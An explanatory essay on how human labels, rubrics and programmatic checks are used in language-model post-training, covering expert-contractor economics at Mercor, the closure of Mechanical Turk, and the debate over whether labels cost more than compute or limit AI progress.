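Pretraining teaches a language model to continue text rather than to answer questions. If someone types "How do I get my deposit back?", a newly pretrained model may continue with more questions like it, because the web has many lists of similar questions. Post-training turns the model into a useful assistant, and it still relies on labels that people write. AI companies can get many of these labels if they pay enough, often $100 an hour or more for an expert's time. Researchers disagree about how much AI progress would slow without these labels.

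### What counts as a label in post-training

Suppose a tenant asks whether a landlord can keep the deposit because the carpet is worn. A lawyer could write a good answer, and the developers would then train the network to predict that answer word by word, as in pretraining.

It is usually quicker to choose an answer than to write one. The lawyer reads two answers from the model and picks the better one. A second network, called a reward model, learns from many such choices to give any answer a score, r. The scores of two answers give the probability that a person would prefer A to B:

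p(A preferred) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted probability that the lawyer chose A is 73%. The cross-entropy loss is 0.31 if the lawyer chose A and 1.31 if the lawyer chose B. After this training, the reward model can score new answers without the lawyer, and the developers train the language model to write answers that score well.

The lawyer could also write a rubric, a list of grading criteria. It might give three points for distinguishing wear from damage and two for stating the deadline for returning a deposit, and subtract four for citing a law that doesn't exist. Another language model can then check any answer against each item. In mathematics and programming, the label can be a reference answer or a set of tests, which an ordinary program can use to check the model's answer.

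*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how about 40 contractors helped train InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, by writing and ranking answers. The training data included written answers to about 13,000 prompts and rankings of the model's own answers to about 33,000. Each ranking covered four to nine answers. Ranking four answers gives preferences for 6 pairs, and ranking nine gives preferences for 36, so the rankings supplied roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million preferences.

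That was much less labelling than the 1.28 million hand labels in ImageNet-1k, but it had a large effect. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. So few labels could have this effect because pretraining had already taught the model most of what it needed to know, and the labels mainly taught it which kind of text people wanted. When two contractors compared answers, they chose the same one only about 73% of the time.

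### How a program can replace the grader

If a program can check answers, nobody has to label each one. GRPO, a training method that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, works as follows:

1. The model writes a group of attempts at the same task.
2. A program checks each attempt and gives it 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail.
3. The program subtracts the group's average from each grade and divides the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the grades vary.
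4. Training makes the attempts with positive results more likely and the others less likely.

If two of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each pass counts as +1.73 and each fail as −0.58. A developer can repeat this with new attempts as often as the computing budget allows, so one task can produce hundreds or thousands of grades.

*Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* (Zhu and Kang, 2025) gives the example of SkyRL-SQL, a model that turns questions into database queries. It started from a pretrained model and, after training on about 600 examples, matched OpenAI's GPT-4o and o4-mini at that task.

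The model learns nothing from this method when every attempt fails, because all the grades then equal the average. If the model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving a task, a group of 64 attempts contains a success only 6% of the time (1 − 0.999⁶⁴), and a group of 1,000 contains one 63% of the time. If the chance is one in a million, all 1,000 attempts will almost always fail. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that this is why developers also need experts to write worked examples. Training on these raises the model's chance of success until automatic checking becomes useful.

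Much professional work has no simple check. A program can't test a market analysis by running it, as it can with code, so somebody has to write down what a good one contains. Mercor recruits experts for AI developers. According to TBPN Digest's *Mercor hits 500m ARR run rate in 17 months* (2025), one of its first jobs was to find 25 academic Olympiad medallists within 24 hours to help with competition mathematics. By September 2025 demand for that kind of help was fading, and customers wanted help with tasks that are harder to score, such as financial analysis.

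Still, once one person has written a rubric, it can be used to grade many answers. If a lawyer who charges $400 an hour spends three hours writing a task and its rubric, the label costs $1,200. If the model attempts the task 1,000 times, the cost is $1.20 per graded attempt, plus the cost of running the model that grades them. Preferences have some of the same advantage because a reward model trained on them can grade any number of answers, but it may grade badly when the answers differ from those it learned from.

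Developers can also build simulated workplaces, in which a program checks the outcome. If the task is to enter an invoice into accounting software, the program checks whether the invoice appears in a copy of that software. In 2026 Mercor bought Deeptune, a start-up that had recreated hundreds of business applications for this purpose. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), argues that a model also needs to know how a particular company does things, including its policies and its standard of quality. That is plausible, though Mercor sells this knowledge.

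Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* gives a rough idea of how much work still lacks a public test. It finds that 29 benchmarks for AI agents include only 924 of the 18,797 tasks in a US database of occupations, or 5%. The count leaves out benchmarks that models have nearly solved and private tasks that companies use for training, so the share of work with some kind of check is probably higher.

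### Errors in expert tasks

The quality of a check depends on the person who wrote it. SWE-bench, a widely used set of programming tasks, takes problem reports from open-source projects and uses each project's tests to decide whether a model has fixed the problem. In 2024 OpenAI had 93 developers review 1,699 of the tasks. It discarded 68% of them, mostly because the description was too vague or the tests could reject a valid solution, and released 500 of the rest as SWE-bench Verified.

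In February 2026 OpenAI reported that many of the 500 tasks were faulty too. Its engineers re-examined 138 that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that the description did not mention, such as a particular function name. In another 18.8%, they checked for features that were not in the description.

OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model often failed, so the error rate for the full set should be lower. But the 82 faulty tasks alone make up 16% of the 500, and three developers had originally reviewed each one. SWE-bench Verified is for testing, but developers also train models on tasks of the same form. In training, a faulty test does more harm than one mislabelled picture because it rejects the same correct solution on every attempt, so its errors do not average out, just as they did not for the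 violas labelled "violin".

### What experts earn

Mercor had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, according to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, which draws on the company's financial documents. That was 70% more than in all of 2025, so the 2025 total was about $360 million. Makers of AI models supplied about 91% of the first-half revenue, and Mercor's largest customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Gross revenue in 2024 was $10 million, according to Hornstein in *Venture’s AI Fever Goes Nuclear*.

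Press reports often give larger numbers because they annualise revenue, usually by multiplying the latest month's by 12. Sacra, which researches private companies, estimates that Mercor's annualised revenue reached $2 billion in June 2026 and $3 billion at the end of October. Mercor had not earned either amount in any actual year.

Gross revenue is everything customers pay, and most of it goes to the contractors. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of the report in The Information, puts the contractors' share at about two thirds, which would be $410 million of the $614 million. At that share, a customer pays about $150 for an hour that earns the contractor $100. According to the same summary, Mercor expects to keep a growing share of revenue, with its gross margin rising from 33% in the second quarter of 2026 to 56% in 2030.

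Palazzolo, in *The Valuation Puzzle of Post-Training AI Startups*, describes the work as rating a model's answers or teaching it a better approach, in subjects such as software engineering, law and medicine. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) cites Bloomberg figures for advertised pay of up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers. Malone (2026), in *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs*, reports offers of $100 an hour or more. By comparison, the median worker on Mechanical Turk earned about $2 an hour in the mid-2010s.

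The advertised rates don't show what most contractors earn. *The work of helping AI destroy work* (The Star, August 2026), reprinted from the New York Times, reported that Mercor was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. That averages about $133 each, or 80 minutes' work at $100 an hour. The total is believable, since two thirds of $2 billion a year is $3.7 million a day.

Experts don't seem to be in short supply at these prices. Foody claims a network of more than five million of them, over 150 times the 30,000 contractors the company was paying each day. Many may lack the skill a particular customer wants, but Mercor's search for 25 Olympiad medallists, who are rare, took a day.

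### Why did Mechanical Turk close?

Mechanical Turk, the marketplace whose workers checked ImageNet's pictures and outlined COCO's objects, closed on 30 September 2026, almost 21 years after it opened. Amazon's only explanation in its notice was that it had decided to close the site "following an assessment", which it did not publish.

Others have offered explanations for Mechanical Turk's closure. In In These Times' *What the End of Amazon’s MTurk Tells Us About Today’s AI Race*, Krista Pawloski, an organiser with the workers' group Turkopticon, argues that Amazon had been withdrawing from the business for years and let competitors such as Prolific and Mercor take its customers. TechSpot's *Amazon is shutting down Mechanical Turk after more than 20 years* (2026) also points to newer rivals and to platforms that use AI. Amazon had stopped accepting new customers in July.

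The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026) suggests that machines have caught up with people on the site's small jobs. It cites a 2023 Swiss study in which up to 46% of the site's workers appeared to be using AI to do their tasks. The workers were summarising medical abstracts, which a chatbot does easily, so the share was probably lower for jobs such as drawing boxes. Even so, a customer who suspects the answers come from a chatbot has good reason to pay for the chatbot directly, and language models can now label many kinds of text for a small fraction of the price.

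Nobody outside Amazon can say how much each of these causes mattered. The closing doesn't show that demand for ordinary people's labels has ended. PYMNTS reports that experts make up 30% of Prolific's participants, so most are not experts, although many of them answer surveys rather than label data. Pawloski told reporters that some insurance and travel companies still used Mechanical Turk and had 35 days to replace it. The workers had no longer than that, and Kauffman writes that most of those she met learned of the closing from one another rather than from Amazon.

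### More labels, or more expensive ones?

AI companies now buy far more labelling work than ImageNet took. Contractors for one supplier, Mercor, received $410 million in the first half of 2026. If they earned an average of $100 an hour, they worked 4.1 million hours, about 30 times the estimated 133,000 hours of checking behind ImageNet.

The number of labels may not have grown. Zhu and Kang assume that an example for post-training costs about $100 to label. At that price, Mercor's entire revenue for the half-year would have bought 6.1 million examples, less than half the 14.2 million pictures in ImageNet. The $100 is a guess, and simple preferences must cost much less. But it is 36,000 times the price of a one-second class check at $10 an hour, so even if the guess is ten times too high, a label now costs 3,600 times as much. Labels cost more because experts charge more per hour and take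 much longer over each one.

The trend over the past year is less clear. In October 2025 Mercor had more than 30,000 contractors and was paying them a total of over $1.5 million a day, according to Briefly's *Mercor pays over $1.5 million a day to humans training AI*. By August 2026 the daily payments had more than doubled while the number of contractors had stayed about the same, so the average contractor's daily pay rose from about $50 to $133. Contractors may have worked longer hours, earned higher rates or both, but only longer hours would have produced more labels.

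Mercor's revenue rose about 36-fold between 2024 and 2025. Hourly pay can't have risen nearly as much, so the company must have sold many more hours of work. Some of those hours may have replaced work customers used to buy from its rivals.

### Do labels cost more than compute?

Zhu and Kang estimate that companies spent 3.1 times as much on human data in 2024 as on the compute for training leading models. They estimated the cost of data by adding up the revenue of the main labelling companies, including Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox. They estimated the cost of compute from published figures for the final training runs of leading models released that year, such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, which they also added up.

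The two totals cover different things. The vendors' revenue includes all their sales, so it counts work unrelated to language models, such as Scale AI's image labelling, and data for models that were never released. The compute total leaves out experiments, failed runs and the cost of building data centres, as Zhu and Kang acknowledge. If experiments and failed runs used 2.1 times as much compute as the final runs, total compute would have cost as much as the data. But the revenue total leaves out labels that AI companies produced with their own staff.

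Zhu and Kang also report that labelling costs grew 88-fold from 2023 to 2024, compared with 1.3-fold for compute. The whole labelling market can't have grown that much. Weinberg's *Scale AI's Sales Nearly Quadrupled in First Half* reports half-year sales of almost $400 million, which fits Scale AI's 2024 revenue of $870 million and implies sales of about $100 million in the same half of 2023. An 88-fold increase on that $100 million alone would be $8.8 billion, ten times Scale AI's revenue for all of 2024. Zhu and Kang say that Mercor, which started from almost nothing, accounts for most of the increase, so they may have averaged the companies' growth rates instead of adding up their sales.

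Their other evidence comes from two models with published training details:

| Model | Training examples | Data cost at $100 each | Compute cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M1 | 140,000 | $14 million | $500,000 | 28 |
| SkyRL-SQL | 600 | $60,000 | $360 | 167 |

The data costs are what people would have charged to write the examples, but Zhu and Kang do not show that anyone paid them. Much of the data could have come from existing collections or from other models. The compute costs cover only reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from graded attempts, and leave out pretraining the models that both projects started from. The table therefore shows that good examples would be expensive to replace compared with one stage of training, but it doesn't establish that labels are the largest cost of building a model.

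Kandpal and Raffel make a claim that sounds similar but concerns pretraining text instead of labels. Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, ask what it would cost to pay people to write all the text that a language model learns from. They assume that a person writes 30 words a minute and earns $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries:

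$3.85 ÷ (30 × 60) ≈ 0.2 cents per word

By one estimate, a trillion words would cost $2.1 billion. For 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024, the same estimate puts the cost of the text at roughly 10 to 1,000 times the cost of training, and for DeepSeek-V3 at 6,000 times. The figures are deliberately low. At 0.2 cents a word, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would have cost $85,560 to write, but its 15th edition cost $32 million.

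Kandpal and Raffel argue that AI companies owe writers money, which is what the "should" in their title means. Developers paid nothing for most of the training text, because the writers had already published it for other reasons. The estimate is therefore not evidence about whether labels are scarce, but it shows how much human work a model gets from pretraining without anyone labelling anything.

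### Would progress slow with fewer expert labels?

Patel thinks models improve mainly because developers give them more and better data. He estimates that teaching a model each skill takes hundreds of experts, who write example answers and rubrics and explain their reasoning. The job advertisements are very specific. One asks for people who can turn old documents into polished Word files, which an office worker could learn to do without hundreds of teachers.

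He also compares the amount of language that people and models learn from. A person hears and reads about 200 million tokens by adulthood, while a leading model trains on tens or hundreds of trillions, which is at least 50,000 times as many. Patel argues that larger models can't close this gap, using a formula that DeepMind fitted in 2022 for its Chinchilla model:

loss = E + A ÷ N^0.34 + B ÷ D^0.28

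Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E, A and B are constants. In a run that splits its compute optimally between parameters and tokens, the parameter term is 0.82 times as large as the data term (0.28 ÷ 0.34). An infinitely large model would have no parameter term, so its data term could be 1.82 times as large for the same loss. It would then need about 8.5 times less data (1.82^(1 ÷ 0.28)), which is close to Patel's figure of ten and far below 50,000.

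This is a good argument that language models learn inefficiently from text, but the trillions of tokens are mostly unlabelled. Patel's evidence on labels is weaker, because it consists largely of the job advertisements and the revenue of the companies behind them. Those show that AI companies buy expert data for many narrow skills, but they don't show that a model needs that much data to learn them. A company with billions to spend on training might buy the data even for a small improvement.

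Patel also points out that models with downloadable weights were only about four months behind the best closed ones. He attributes this to data, because developers can train on a rival model's answers more easily than they can copy its training methods. Published research and staff who change jobs could also explain part of the lag. But if Patel is right, expert labels are scarce only for the company that first pays for them.

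Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks spending on expert labels matters much less. He estimates that AI progress would be less than 25% slower if each company's spending on expert-made examples stayed at about $100 million a year. Companies would have to cut their spending to stay within that limit. Model makers paid one supplier, Mercor, about $559 million in the first half of 2026. Even split equally among ten companies, that is a rate of about $112 million a year each.

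Greenblatt argues in part that AI companies spend far more on researchers and on compute for experiments. Some of that research improves data, for example by finding better ways to filter web pages, but the researchers don't label individual examples. Greenblatt also expects AI to take over much of the remaining work, because most labelling requires sound judgement, not expertise the model lacks. Foody's account of Mercor gives this some support. The company spends three times as much on running AI models as on employee salaries, though this excludes its contractors.

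Greenblatt's other main argument is that skills transfer. Anthropic doesn't seem to hire many mathematicians or security experts to label data, yet its models keep improving in both fields. Outsiders can't easily check this, because companies such as Mercor do the hiring, and Mercor's early work for AI developers included recruiting Olympiad medallists for mathematics. Programs can also check many of the answers in mathematics and computer security, so progress there is weak evidence that a model could learn to write a good legal memo without lawyers' help.

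Greenblatt also says that spending on labels isn't growing very fast, but according to Mercor's accounts, its revenue in the first half of 2026 was 3.4 times its average for a half-year in 2025. Mercor may have taken some of that business from rivals, but the total is too large to be a minor expense for its customers.

The 25% is Greenblatt's judgement, and nobody has tested it by training two leading models that differ only in how many expert labels they get. A high cost doesn't settle the question either, since a company can spend a great deal on something that adds little. Even the cost is uncertain, because AI companies don't publish what they spend on labels. Zhu and Kang have asked the organisations that track compute to track the cost of human data as well.
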